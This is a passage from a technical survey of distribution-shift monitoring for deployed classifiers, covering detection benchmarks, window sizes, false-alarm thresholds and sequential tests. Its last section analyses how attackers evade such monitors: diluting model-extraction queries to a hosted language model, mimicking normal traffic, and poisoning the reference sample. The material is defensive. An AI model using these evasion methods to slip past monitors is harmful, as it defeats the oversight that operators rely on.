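| Tuned model on softmax outputs, scores | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| MMDAgg | 43 | 58 | 79 |
| Deep kernel | 36 | 56 | 65 |

Most of the gain at 100 inputs came from the better model rather than from using scores. The tuned classifier on pixels nearly matched KS tests on softmax outputs at 100 and 1,000 inputs and beat them 87% to 79% at 10,000. However, it required training new models for every window.

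Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, found a stronger advantage for domain classifiers. They used 130,486 photographs of the retina from 31,805 patients. The deployed classifier graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale. They created most shifts by choosing which images to include, without altering them, so each image could also have appeared in the reference data. A window might contain only images from women, only images from patients with other eye diseases, or only images of merely adequate quality.

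The comparison covered average domain-classifier scores, a deep kernel, and KS tests on the grading model's softmax outputs. The table gives detection rates in percent after training on 1,000 images from each distribution. The deep kernel used images of 96 × 96 pixels because larger ones required too much memory, so the table also shows the domain classifier at that size.

| Shift | Test and image width | 10 test images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
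|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | Domain classifier, 512 | 36 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| | Domain classifier, 96 | 17 | 64 | 94 | 100 |
| | Deep kernel, 96 | 11 | 26 | 40 | 100 |
| Lower image quality | Domain classifier, 512 | 14 | 47 | 81 | 100 |
| | Domain classifier, 96 | 7 | 23 | 45 | 98 |
| | Deep kernel, 96 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 42 |
| Women only | Domain classifier, 512 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
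| | Domain classifier, 96 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| | Deep kernel, 96 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 18 |

Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. A domain classifier detected a shift in patients' sex in 79% of tests of 500 images, but only after training on 30,000 images. Shifts toward a single ethnic group were easiest to detect when that group was rare in the reference data. After training on 100 images, the classifier detected windows of only White patients every time. It needed 2,000 training images to detect windows of only Latin American patients, who already made up 70% of the reference data, almost every time.

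Detection also depended on the domain classifier's network. With 100 test images, a 50-layer network detected the quality shift 81% of the time, an 18-layer network 74%, and a small network with four convolutional layers 6%, barely above the false alarm rate.

The column headings count only test images, which leaves out much of the data the domain classifier needs. To detect 81% of quality shifts with 100 test images, it also needed 1,000 training images from the shifted distribution. Together these would fill eleven of the running example's windows. KS tests on softmax outputs needed no training images from the shifted distribution. They detected the shift towards patients with other eye diseases perfectly with 100 new images, while the domain classifier needed another 500 for training to match them. The domain classifier did better on the quality shift.

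These results contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who found deep kernels more powerful than classifier tests. Koch and colleagues suspect that researchers know more about training classifiers well than about training kernels. But their comparison does not test the original method, because they trained the kernel to maximise MMD itself instead of the signal-to-noise criterion that Liu and colleagues recommend. They had found no benefit from that criterion in earlier work.

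### How the ranking depends on the shift

Because the 2019 benchmark averages over ten kinds of shift, its ranking depends on which kinds it includes. With 100 inputs, the tuned classifier on pixels and the KS tests on softmax outputs had almost equal detection rates overall, at 46% and 47%. On the three noise shifts alone, the tuned classifier averaged 50% and the KS tests 26%. The tuned classifier detected weak noise in 40% of tests with 100 inputs and 80% with 10,000. When Kübler and colleagues trained the same kind of model on softmax outputs, it detected weak noise in only 3% of tests at both sizes. The noise is probably easier to find in MNIST's pixels because most of them are exactly black before the noise is added.

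Medical images show a similar pattern. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tests on the classifier's outputs were clearly better at detecting changes in class proportions. When the mammography scanner changed, with 250 examinations per window, these tests detected 25% of shifts, while MMD on image embeddings detected at least 80%, except when the embeddings came from a network with random weights, which did worse. In the 2019 benchmark, by contrast, an untrained encoder was the best reduction for MMD. Random features may capture rotated digits and heavy noise but not the subtler differences between scanners.

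Whether some reductions detect a shift can also depend on the deployed model's task. Other eye diseases probably change the grading model's predictions, which would explain why KS tests on its outputs detected them so easily. Patients' sex has little visible connection with the grade, and the same tests did not detect a shift in it.

### Windows of 16 to 64 images

Almansour and Tonguz tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, smaller than the running example's, for drones that may have to react before they can collect 100 images. Their November 2026 study compares two open-source libraries of window tests, Alibi Detect and NannyML, on image embeddings. They ran three classifiers of aerial photographs on two new collections, using only the classes that the collections shared. The change of collection lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points.

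Larger windows generally raised the detection rate, though the size of the increase depended on the test, the classifier and the collection. Alibi Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, run on embeddings from an 18-layer network, did well even with 16 images. This test compares the same two cumulative curves as the KS test but adds up the squared gaps between them instead of taking the largest gap. NannyML's Hellinger distance test, which compares histograms, had a low detection rate with small windows. Sixteen values leave most histogram bins empty or nearly empty, which may explain the difference.

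Tests at this sample size also need a large shift to succeed. An 18-layer network of this type produces 512 features per image. With a Bonferroni correction for all 512, a KS test on 16 images needs a gap of about 0.56 in at least one feature to detect a shift. Replacing all the photographs can produce a gap that large, but a shift in a tenth of them cannot. A similar correction probably explains part of the advantage that Bar-Shalom and colleagues found for their coverage test in small ImageNet windows.

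The same test can also run at different speeds in different libraries. Alibi Detect's KS test ran faster than NannyML's, and its MMD test ran faster still because it used a graphics processor. Almansour and Tonguz did not include the time needed to collect the window, because it depends on the application.

Their main comparison gives detection rates only for shifted windows, so it does not show which test best separates shifted from unshifted windows. If the two libraries set their thresholds differently, that could explain part of the difference in their tests' detection rates.

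### False alarms, repetitions and real data

The studies differ in how carefully they check false alarms. Koch and colleagues found false alarm rates near the intended 5% for all three methods. Kübler and colleagues measured rates of 4.8% and 4.3% on two datasets outside the image benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues included unshifted windows, but their summary tables give only detection rates for shifts. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) counts the days with an alarm in a 30-day simulation without drift.

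Pullu and colleagues added two tests to the benchmark and ran each on 60 comparisons without a shift. The first, a fast approximation of MMD with a permutation threshold, had false alarm rates compatible with 5%. The second, an average of one-dimensional Wasserstein distances with a fixed threshold, gave false alarms 50% to 100% of the time, so its detection rates at that threshold mean little. Sixty comparisons give only a rough estimate, since three false alarms would be consistent with any true rate from about 2% to 14%.

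Detection rates are similarly uncertain. Each entry in the benchmark's table by type of shift comes from 30 tests, so chance could move it by up to 18 percentage points in either direction. The overall rates come from about 300 tests each, with a margin of up to 6 points, so the difference between 47% and 28% is much better established than the difference between 47% and 43%. Rabanser and colleagues also varied only the held-out images across the five splits, not the images used to train the reductions, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how much the results would change with a newly trained classifier.

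Researchers know exactly what changed in a simulated shift, but real shifts may be subtler and messier. The 2019 benchmark found a real one by accident. Researchers usually treat MNIST's official split into training and test images as random, but the tests detected a difference between the two sets. The domain classifier's most distinctive images were often 6s. A KS test on the pixels of the 6s then gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

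Real data can also contain differences unrelated to the shift under study. Pullu and colleagues divided their Trendyol table into 50 blocks and compared each block with a reference sample. They created an artificial label, changed the rule defining it in some blocks, and included it among the tested columns, so the test used labels. Exact MMD raised an alarm at 98% of the positions where they had changed nothing. The same code had reproduced the 2019 detection rate at 1,000 inputs to within one percentage point.

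They suspect that MMD did not follow the injected changes partly because the bandwidth varied between blocks. The bandwidth is a less convincing explanation for the alarms themselves, because the median rule does not affect the level of a permutation test. The reference and block rows came from different parts of the table, so the test may well have detected real differences between them. One unchanged block, for example, contained product collections that were 19% larger on average than those in the reference data.

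The fast approximation of MMD did much better with a threshold based on 29 unchanged blocks. It raised an alarm at 3% of unchanged positions and 80% of changed ones when the new rule altered 5% to 10% of all labels in the table. It detected none of the changes when the rule altered less than 0.6% of labels. The threshold is uncertain because a single unusual block largely determined it.

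## Setting the window, the reference sample and the alarm threshold

The comparisons in the previous section tested one window at a time, usually at level 0.05. A deployed monitor tests window after window for months, which changes what threshold is sensible. In the running example, suppose 100 images arrive every hour and the team tests them at the end of the hour.

### False alarms over a year

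If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, testing at level 0.05 raises the first false alarm after 20 windows on average, and the chance of at least one in 30 windows is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With hourly windows, the team would investigate about 438 false alarms a year (0.05 × 8,760). Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any fixed-sample test repeated over an unending stream eventually raises a false alarm, even if the model is stable.

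One expected false alarm a year from 8,760 tests requires a significance level of 1/8,760, or about 0.00011. A permutation test needs at least 8,759 shuffles to produce a p-value that small, which adds up to about 77 million shuffles a year. With exactly 8,759 shuffles per test, the monitor raises an alarm only if the test statistic is larger for the real split than for every shuffle, so the result depends partly on which shuffles are drawn. Using more shuffles reduces this variation.

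Even at this significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 63%, and about one team in 20 would have one within the first 19 days. Keeping the yearly chance at 5% would require a significance level of about 0.000006.

The simplest remedy is to test less often. A team that tests once a day, on all 2,400 images, can use a level of 0.0027 and needs only 364 shuffles per test. But a severe shift that starts in the morning may go unnoticed until the next day.

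### Window size

A stricter significance level reduces power. For example, a monitor that compares the window's average classifier confidence with the reference average needs 2.8 times as many images at level 0.00011 as at level 0.05 to detect a given shift with 80% power.

Larger windows restore the power but take longer to fill. The table gives the average number of images between the start of a shift and the alarm, for shifts of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 standard deviation of a single image's confidence. Every row allows one false alarm a year, so smaller windows use a stricter significance level because they require more tests. The calculation assumes that the shift starts at the beginning of a window and that the reference sample is large enough for its sampling error to be negligible.

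| Window | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35,000 | 545 | 32 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 115 | 100 |
| 400 | 580 | 400 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

No window size is best for all three shifts. *Background*, in the documentation for the open-source library Alibi Detect, also notes that a large window delays the response to severe drift, while a small one is unreliable for slight drift. A team can run windows of 25 and 400 side by side and halve the significance level of each test, which keeps the expected number of false alarms at one a year.

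These figures assume that the size of the shift is known. For real images, the team can choose the window as it would choose the number of dimensions, by injecting a shift into held-out data:

1. Take images that belong to neither the training data nor the reference sample.
2. Apply the smallest shift the team would want to know about, such as darkening a fifth of the images.
3. For each candidate size, draw several hundred windows and run the complete test at the level planned for deployment.
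4. Choose the smallest window with enough power, such as 80%.

Some image datasets have ready-made shifted versions. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) uses CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

With 200 simulated windows, a measured power of 80% has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. The true margin is wider if the windows reuse the same thousand images. A window size chosen by running the simulation at significance level 0.05 would be far too small for a test deployed at 0.00011.

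Very large windows cause a different problem, because the test detects differences too small to matter. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of another monitoring library, describes a test on an autoencoder's average reconstruction error that computes its p-value as if the window never held more than 75 images. An alarm then requires the average to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations, however large the window. In a window of 1,000 unchanged images, a rise that large would be a chance fluctuation of six standard errors, so the result is no longer a real p-value. The cap in effect sets a minimum shift, which a team could also state explicitly as its threshold.

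### Size and age of the reference sample

As with classifier scores, enlarging the reference sample soon stops adding much power. With windows of 100 images, going from 1,000 to 10,000 reference images lowers the standard error of the difference in averages by only 4%, so a reference sample about ten times the size of the window is usually enough.

A larger reference sample still helps to control false alarms, because the monitor compares every window with the same reference images. Any error in their average therefore affects every test that year. The permutation test's guarantee on the false alarm rate holds on average over all the reference samples the team might have drawn, but the team has only one. With 1,000 reference images and a level meant to give one false alarm a year, the expected number is about 0.5 if the reference average is exactly right and about 3 if it is off by two standard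 errors. With 10,000 images, the numbers are 0.9 and 1.2.

The reference sample should come from the period for which the team has measured the classifier's accuracy. After an approved change, such as a new camera, the old sample may trigger an alarm in every window, so the team needs a new sample. Automatically replacing the sample with recent data is risky because it hides slow changes. If average brightness drifts by 0.005 standard deviations a day and the monitor always compares with data from a week earlier, the difference is only 0.035 standard deviations, which a window of 100 will almost never reveal. Over a year the drift adds up to 1.8 standard deviations. Recent data may also already contain shifted inputs, which is a greater danger when someone is trying to evade the monitor.

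### Matching the reference sample to the context

Some variation is expected and shouldn't raise an alarm. Suppose that half of the reference images come from daytime and half from night, and that every night image is darker than every daytime one. The KS statistic for brightness between a night window and the reference sample is then 0.5, far above the 0.142 that a single test needs to reject at level 0.05, so the monitor raises an alarm every night. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) note in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* that teams often respond by making the monitor less sensitive, which also hides the changes they care about.

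A simple remedy is to compare each window only with reference images from the same context, such as the same time of day or the same site. Each comparison then has fewer reference images. If the 1,000 images are spread evenly over 24 hours, matching by hour leaves about 42, and the gap needed for a KS alarm rises from 0.142 to 0.25. Matching only on day and night leaves 500 and raises the gap only to 0.149.

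If a window mixes contexts, the team can draw a reference subsample with the same mix. For example, if 70% of the window's images come from site A and 30% from site B, and the reference sample has 500 images from each site, the team would keep all 500 from A and a random 214 from B.

Subsampling becomes unreliable when the context has many dimensions. In one of Cobb and Van Looveren's experiments, the context was a classifier's predictions over six groups of ImageNet classes, and a test with matched subsamples no longer kept its false-alarm rate at the chosen level. Their own method modifies the MMD test by weighting pairs of images so that mainly those with similar contexts count. It also replaces free shuffling: a classifier estimates, from the context alone, how likely each image is to belong to the window, and each shuffle assigns images to the window with those probabilities. The shuffled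 samples therefore differ in context by about as much as the real ones do.

This version's false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen significance level when the windows contained only some of the six groups. It had more power than ordinary MMD when the images within one or two groups changed, and about the same power when those in three or more groups changed.

A matched monitor does not detect changes in the context itself. If a hospital matches on the predicted disease, a pneumonia outbreak no longer raises an alarm, although such a shift can make the classifier much less accurate. The team should match only on variation it has decided to accept. It can still monitor the mix of contexts separately, for example with a chi-squared test.

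### Calibrating to an average run length

The average run length is the average number of tests until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. For independent tests at level α, it is 1/α. But a team that wants a fast response may test after every new image, using a window of the latest 100 images, so consecutive windows share 99 images. Each test on its own still has level α, but it is less likely to raise a false alarm if the previous test didn't. False alarms therefore come in clusters, and the average run length exceeds 1/α by an unknown factor.

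Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, set the thresholds by simulation. With 1,000 reference images and a window of 100, their procedure works like this:

1. Draw 199 reference images at random and treat them as a short stream. The other 801 act as the reference sample.
2. Slide the window along the stream and compute the statistic at each of its 100 positions.
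3. Repeat this for many thousands of random streams.
4. Set the first threshold so that a share α of the streams exceeds it, where α is 1 divided by the target run length. Discard those streams, set the second threshold so that a share α of the remaining ones exceeds it, and continue through all 100 positions.
5. Keep the last threshold for all later tests. By then, every image in the window has passed through as many earlier tests as it ever will.

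In simulations with 1,000 reference points and windows of 25, the average run length was within about 1% of the target, while two older methods missed it by 15% to 25%. These are averages over 100 reference sets, so a detector built on any one of them could deviate more. Cobb and colleagues also ran tests on tissue scans from several hospitals, using an autoencoder to reduce each scan to 32 numbers. With 20,000 reference scans, a window of 100 and a target of 5,000, the average run length was 4,949. When the scans came from a new hospital, the detector raised the alarm after 53 scans on average, so it did not need a full window of new data.

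The method needs a large reference sample. Alibi Detect recommends about ten times the target run length. In the running example, testing after every image and allowing one false alarm a year means a target run length of 876,000 images, which requires nearly nine million reference images. By the same rule, 1,000 reference images support a run length of about 100 images, or one hour. DataEval has a cruder option that sets the alarm bounds from the spread of a statistic over chunks of reference data. A sample of 1,000 gives only ten chunks of 100, too few to set a bound for a one-in-8,760 event without assuming the shape of the distribution.

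### Tests that stay valid at every moment

Some tests limit the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, however long the monitor runs. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, build one from an imaginary game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1. At each step a reference image x and a new image y arrive, and the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ · (g(x) − g(y)),

where g is a score between −1/2 and 1/2 that tends to be higher for reference images, and λ sets the size and direction of the bet. The bettor chooses both from earlier pairs only. If nothing has changed, x and y are interchangeable, so the average factor is 1 and no strategy makes money on average. A wealth process of this kind is called a test martingale. Ville's inequality says that its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, so an alarm at a wealth of 20 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over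 the whole life of the monitor.

After a shift, the wealth can grow exponentially. If each bet raises or lowers the wealth by 20%, and 80% of bets win, the wealth reaches 20 after about 30 pairs.

In this version every new image uses up a fresh reference image, so a sample of 1,000 would last ten hours. Reusing the sample makes the comparisons dependent. In the toy example with reference values 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the chance that one new value exceeds them all is 1/6. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that three new values in a row all exceed them would be 1/216. The true probability is 1/56, because after one such value it is more likely that the reference values were low by chance.

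Kuang and Xia turn this dependence into an exact rule. The n reference values divide the line into n + 1 gaps. When nothing has changed, the t-th new value falls into a given gap with probability

(1 + number of earlier new values in that gap) / (n + t).

For the toy sequence this gives 1/6 × 2/7 × 3/8 = 1/56. A bettor who predicts the gaps better than the rule gains wealth, and the guarantee holds even though the reference sample stays fixed. The bettor can bet that new values are higher or lower than before, or that they are more or less spread out. In simulations, bets on higher or lower values almost never detected a symmetric change in spread within 1,000 inputs, while bets on spread almost always did. Averaging the two wealths covers both cases, and the average is always at least half the larger wealth.

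Kuang and Xia applied the method to the entropy of a classifier's outputs on CIFAR-10-C. With only 50 reference images, the higher-or-lower bet detected the most severe corruptions within 20 images in 80% of trials. These shifts were strong and present from the first image.

A fixed reference sample limits what such a monitor can detect, however long it runs. Unlimited deployment data would determine the new distribution exactly, but the team would still have only the reference sample to estimate the old one. Kuang and Xia prove an upper limit on the power of any procedure whose false alarm guarantee holds for all distributions. With 1,000 normally distributed reference scores, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations and α = 0.05, no such procedure can have power above 47%.

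Real shifts often come after a long quiet period, which can make a bettor slower to detect them. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) studies an earlier fixed-reference method that applies a small penalty to each bet to allow for error in the reference sample. Bets placed before the shift therefore lose wealth, which the bettor has to win back afterwards. In one simulation, the method's median detection delay was 24 inputs for an immediate shift and 216 for a shift after 4,000 unchanged inputs.

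The newer method divides the initial wealth among many bettors, each of whom holds cash until a different starting time, so the one who starts right after the shift has lost nothing by then. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the shift, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. The penalty still applies. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence, it is about 4.3 percentage points, and the method can't reliably detect a shift that moves the average rank of new scores by less than that.

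The delay still grows with the logarithm of the quiet period, and Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that this is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A monitor that controls only the average run length avoids this growth. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to build one. Roughly, each new bettor gets a full unit of wealth instead of a share of a single unit, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches A, which guarantees an average run length of at least A. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) notes that the chance of a false alarm within the first m steps is then at most m/A. With hourly steps and A = 8,760, it is at most 8.2% for the first 30 days.

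If a false alarm takes someone an hour to check, a guaranteed run length is probably enough. The stricter guarantee suits a monitor whose alarm takes the classifier out of service. Sequential methods can also track the classifier's error rate instead of its inputs, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does.

### Thresholds without permutations

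A team that keeps separate hourly windows can avoid the 8,759 shuffles by choosing a statistic whose distribution under no change is known. The KS formula given earlier works at any significance level. For one coordinate, the gap needed to raise an alarm increases from 0.142 at level 0.05 to 0.232 at level 0.00011. With ten softmax outputs and a Bonferroni correction, it increases from 0.182 to 0.258, so the monitor will usually miss a shift that affects less than a quarter of the images. Testing windows of 400 every four hours lowers the gap needed for the ten outputs to 0.137, with the same number of false alarms a year.

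The threshold for the martingale version of MMD described earlier rises from 1.645 to 3.69. Chatterjee and Ramdas compare this version with two others whose statistics also approximately follow a normal distribution. Block-MMD computes the statistic within separate blocks of data and averages the results. Cross-MMD splits each sample in half and checks whether both halves show the same difference. In their simulations, the martingale and cross versions had more power than block-MMD.

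The normal approximation holds for large samples, and its errors matter more when the level is strict. An error of 0.001 in the false alarm probability hardly matters at level 0.05, but at level 0.00011 it would mean about ten false alarms a year instead of one. With 100 images per window, the team should check the threshold by simulation before using it.

### Video frames and other dependent inputs

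All these thresholds assume that the images are independent draws. Suppose the camera records clips of ten nearly identical frames, so a window of 100 frames contains ten clips and the reference sample contains 100 clips. The window then holds about as much information as ten independent images, but a permutation test that shuffles single frames treats it as 100 independent ones. If the test compares average scores at level 0.05, it gives a false alarm on about half of the windows with no shift. Even a correlation of 0.1 between frames of the same clip raises the false alarm rate to about 15%.

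A block permutation test shuffles whole clips. If the 110 clips are independent and come from the same distribution, any ten of them were equally likely to form the window, and the test keeps its level again. It has only the power that ten clips can give. (Block-MMD does not solve this problem, because its blocks serve to simplify the threshold.)

Shuffling blocks accounts only for dependence within each block. If all the clips from one morning show the same parked truck, the clips also depend on each other, and the team needs longer blocks. In continuous video, neighbouring blocks always depend on each other a little, so the test's significance level is only approximate. Longer blocks also mean there are fewer to shuffle. If each window of 100 frames is a single clip, the reference sample holds only ten comparable clips, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/11 and the test cannot raise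 an alarm at level 0.05. The team then has to build each window from several clips, for example by keeping one frame from each and waiting longer to fill the window.

Some sequential tests also allow dependence. Saha and Ramdas cover a two-state chain in which each value depends on the one before, and Shekhar and Ramdas cover distributions that change over time, but neither is an obvious model of video.

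### Checking the monitor on unchanged data

Before relying on the monitor, the team can run it on data in which nothing important has changed:

1. Choose a past period in which the classifier worked normally. Leave out any images that served to fit the reduction, to form the reference sample or to set the threshold.
2. Run the complete monitor on these images in their original order, with the same windows, matching and correction for multiple tests as in deployment, and record every p-value.
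3. Compare the p-values with a uniform distribution, as Cobb and Van Looveren do. For 100 independent p-values, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves should be below about 0.136 in 95% of cases.
4. Count the alarms at a loose level. At level 0.05, 500 windows should give between about 16 and 35. The team can't check a level of 0.00011 directly in this way, because it would take about 26,000 windows without a single alarm, or three years of hourly tests, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.
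5. If there are too many alarms, pool these images with the reference sample, shuffle them all, divide them again and repeat the run. If the excess persists, the fault lies in the test or its threshold. If it disappears, the cause is dependence between images, expected variation in context, or a real difference between the two periods.
6. For a monitor that tests after every image, start it at many different points and compare the average time to the first alarm with the target.
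7. Inject the shift used to choose the window size, starting partway through a window, and measure how long the alarm takes.

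## Shifts made by someone who wants to avoid detection

Most of the shifts considered so far, such as a new camera or a missing class, happen by accident. An adversary can choose the shift after the team has chosen the test. The test's level still holds, because it concerns only windows in which nothing has changed. But a test with 90% power against darkened images may miss a change designed to keep the test statistic small. Every fixed reduction discards information, so anyone who knows the reduction can look for changes that do not alter its output. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most drift detectors treat change as independent of the deployed classifier, which leaves them open to manipulation.

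An adversary's inputs usually have to serve a purpose, a constraint that accidental shifts don't have. How much this helps the monitor depends on what the adversary wants.

### Windows of queries to a language model

In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries to a hosted language model and trains a copy on the answers. Each query can look ordinary, because attackers often use encyclopedia text or exam-style questions, so a detector that scores single queries has little to work with. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test windows of 1,500 queries instead:

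1. Convert each query to an embedding with a fixed, publicly available network.
2. Draw 20 batches of 1,500 queries from past normal traffic and compute squared MMD between the window and each batch, averaging over four bandwidths.
3. Average the 20 results and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from normal queries alone.

In tests on 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector raised an alarm for 0.3% of windows without hostile queries. It raised an alarm for 59% of windows when 5% of the queries were hostile, 94% when 10% were hostile, and all windows when 25% or more were hostile.

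These averages combine very different results. Four of the normal sources were standard language tasks, and for each, the attacker sent either random sequences of words or real Wikipedia text. The table gives detection rates in percent.

| Normal queries | Random words, 5% hostile | Wikipedia text, 5% hostile | Wikipedia text, 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 88 | 53 | 100 |
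| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65 | 11 | 100 |
| Reading questions (SQuAD) | 86 | 4 | 61 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 91 | 4 | 51 |

SQuAD and BoolQ are themselves built from Wikipedia articles, which probably explains why Wikipedia text blends in so well there.

### How dilution hides a shift

The jump between 5% and 10% follows from the definition of MMD. Let P be the distribution of normal queries, A the distribution of hostile queries, and r the fraction of queries in the window that are hostile.

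1. The window's distribution is (1 − r)·P + r·A.
2. A mean embedding is an average, so the window's mean embedding is (1 − r)·μ_P + r·μ_A.
3. Subtracting μ_P leaves r·(μ_A − μ_P).
4. MMD is the length of this difference. Therefore

MMD²(P, window) = r² · MMD²(P, A).

Squared MMD is proportional to the square of the hostile share of traffic. If 10% of the traffic in a window is hostile, squared MMD is 1/100 of its value for a purely hostile window, and if 5% is hostile, it is 1/400.

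If the window and the reference batch both contain n inputs, the chance variation of squared MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A shift becomes detectable roughly when r² · MMD²(P, A) exceeds a constant times 1/n, so

smallest detectable r ≈ constant / (√n · MMD(P, A)).

The smallest detectable share therefore shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the window size. Schrab and Kim (2024) prove in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* that no test can improve on this rate in the worst case. The smallest MMD that a test can reliably detect, whatever the two distributions, shrinks at the same rate.

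Going from 100 to 1,500 queries makes the smallest detectable share about 3.9 times smaller. By this rule, 10% hostile traffic in a window of 100 is as hard to detect as 2.6% in a window of 1,500. Liu, Guo and Dong measured the effect of window size on five of their 14 combinations:

| Window | Detected at 5% hostile | Detected at 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,500 queries | 74.4% | 93.6% |

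At 100 queries the detector is therefore almost useless against diluted attacks. The square root also limits how much larger windows help. Lowering the detectable share from 5% to 0.5% would take windows of 150,000 queries and larger reference batches. If the reference stays at 1,000 inputs, enlarging the window beyond 1,000 queries lowers the detectable share by at most about 30%.

Dilution also slows the attacker. An attacker who needs 10,000 answers and keeps to 2% of the traffic has to spread those requests over 500,000 queries in total. A monitor that forces the share down to 1% doubles that total, so it delays the copying even if it never raises an alarm. Weak signals might also add up across windows, but the study tests each window separately.

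The same arithmetic applies when the service provider is the adversary. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider that advertises one language model but secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. Customers can check for this by comparing the responses with those of the advertised model. When a compressed version of the model supplied 20% of the responses, the power of an MMD test fell to about 5%, the test's false-positive rate.

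### Why the threshold is stricter than 5%

Liu, Guo and Dong set their threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between two normal batches. One would expect this to give a false alarm rate of 5%, but they measured 0.3%. The measured rate is lower because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while the score is the average of twenty comparisons.

The size of the effect follows from the variance formula given earlier for MMD, which is 8V²/n² for two batches of n inputs. Of the factor of 8, 2 comes from pairs within the window, 2 from pairs within the reference batch and 4 from pairs between the two. Averaging over 20 independent reference batches leaves the first part unchanged and divides the other two by 20, so the total falls from 8 to 2.3 and the standard deviation falls to 54% of its former value. A threshold 1.64 standard deviations above zero for a single comparison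 is then 3.1 of the smaller standard deviations above zero for the average, which a normal distribution exceeds only 0.1% of the time.

The measurements fit this explanation. The false alarm rate was 5.3% with one comparison per window, and 0.3%, 1.1% and 0.3% with five, ten and twenty. When 5% of the traffic was hostile, the detection rate was 56% with one comparison and 61% with twenty. Averaging did not reduce detection here, because it reduces the noise in the score without lowering its expected value.

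A team that wanted a true 5% false alarm rate could calibrate on averaged scores, which would lower the threshold by nearly half and the smallest detectable share by about a quarter. But even at a rate of 0.3%, a monitor that tests every hour would raise about 26 false alarms a year.

The strict threshold also makes it hard to compare MMD with other detectors. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic relative to its spread, caught 71% of windows with 5% hostile queries, more than MMD did. But its false alarm rate was 14%, so the results don't show which statistic is better at the same false alarm rate. False alarm rates may also be higher in real use, because traffic to a live service changes over time, while the normal test queries came from the same datasets as the reference queries.

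### What adaptive attackers gained and lost

For one attack on a classifier of film reviews, Liu, Guo and Dong also tested two versions with queries chosen to resemble normal traffic more closely. When 5% of traffic was hostile, detection fell from 84% to 70% for one version and 78% for the other. At 10% or more, the monitor still caught every window.

Doing this reduced the accuracy of the attackers' copy from 76% to 67% in both cases. Guessing gives about 50% because the task has only two answers, so the copy lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

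This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers one task and two fairly simple adaptations. Liu, Guo and Dong warn that a stronger attacker might match normal traffic more closely without losing as much accuracy.

### Hostile data in the reference sample

A monitor that updates its reference sample from recent traffic may add the attacker's queries to that sample. Liu, Guo and Dong added hostile queries to the reference pool and recalculated the threshold. The table gives the percentage of windows that triggered an alarm.

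| Hostile share of the reference | Window with 0% hostile | 5% hostile | 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

With 5% contamination, the monitor raises a false alarm for 63% of clean windows and almost never reacts to windows with 5% hostile traffic. The dilution formula explains the whole table. If a share c of the reference is hostile, the mean embeddings differ by (r − c)·(μ_A − μ_P), so

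MMD²(reference, window) = (r − c)² · MMD²(P, A).

The result depends only on the size of the gap between the two shares. All four cells with a gap of 5 points lie between 57% and 63%, and both cells with a gap of 10 points lie between 90% and 94%. When the shares are equal, the test has nothing to detect.

A sudden run of alarms can therefore come from a contaminated reference. Refreshing the reference with more recent traffic would be the worst response. A team can check for contamination by keeping a small sample of inputs from a trusted source, never updating it automatically, and occasionally testing the current reference against it.

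Statistical corrections help less. Nafshi and Makar (2023), in *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data*, study samples in which some inputs from one have ended up in the other. If those inputs were a random selection of known size, the team could correct MMD by a simple factor. An attacker's selection may not be random, so Nafshi and Makar estimate upper and lower bounds on the true MMD instead of a single value.

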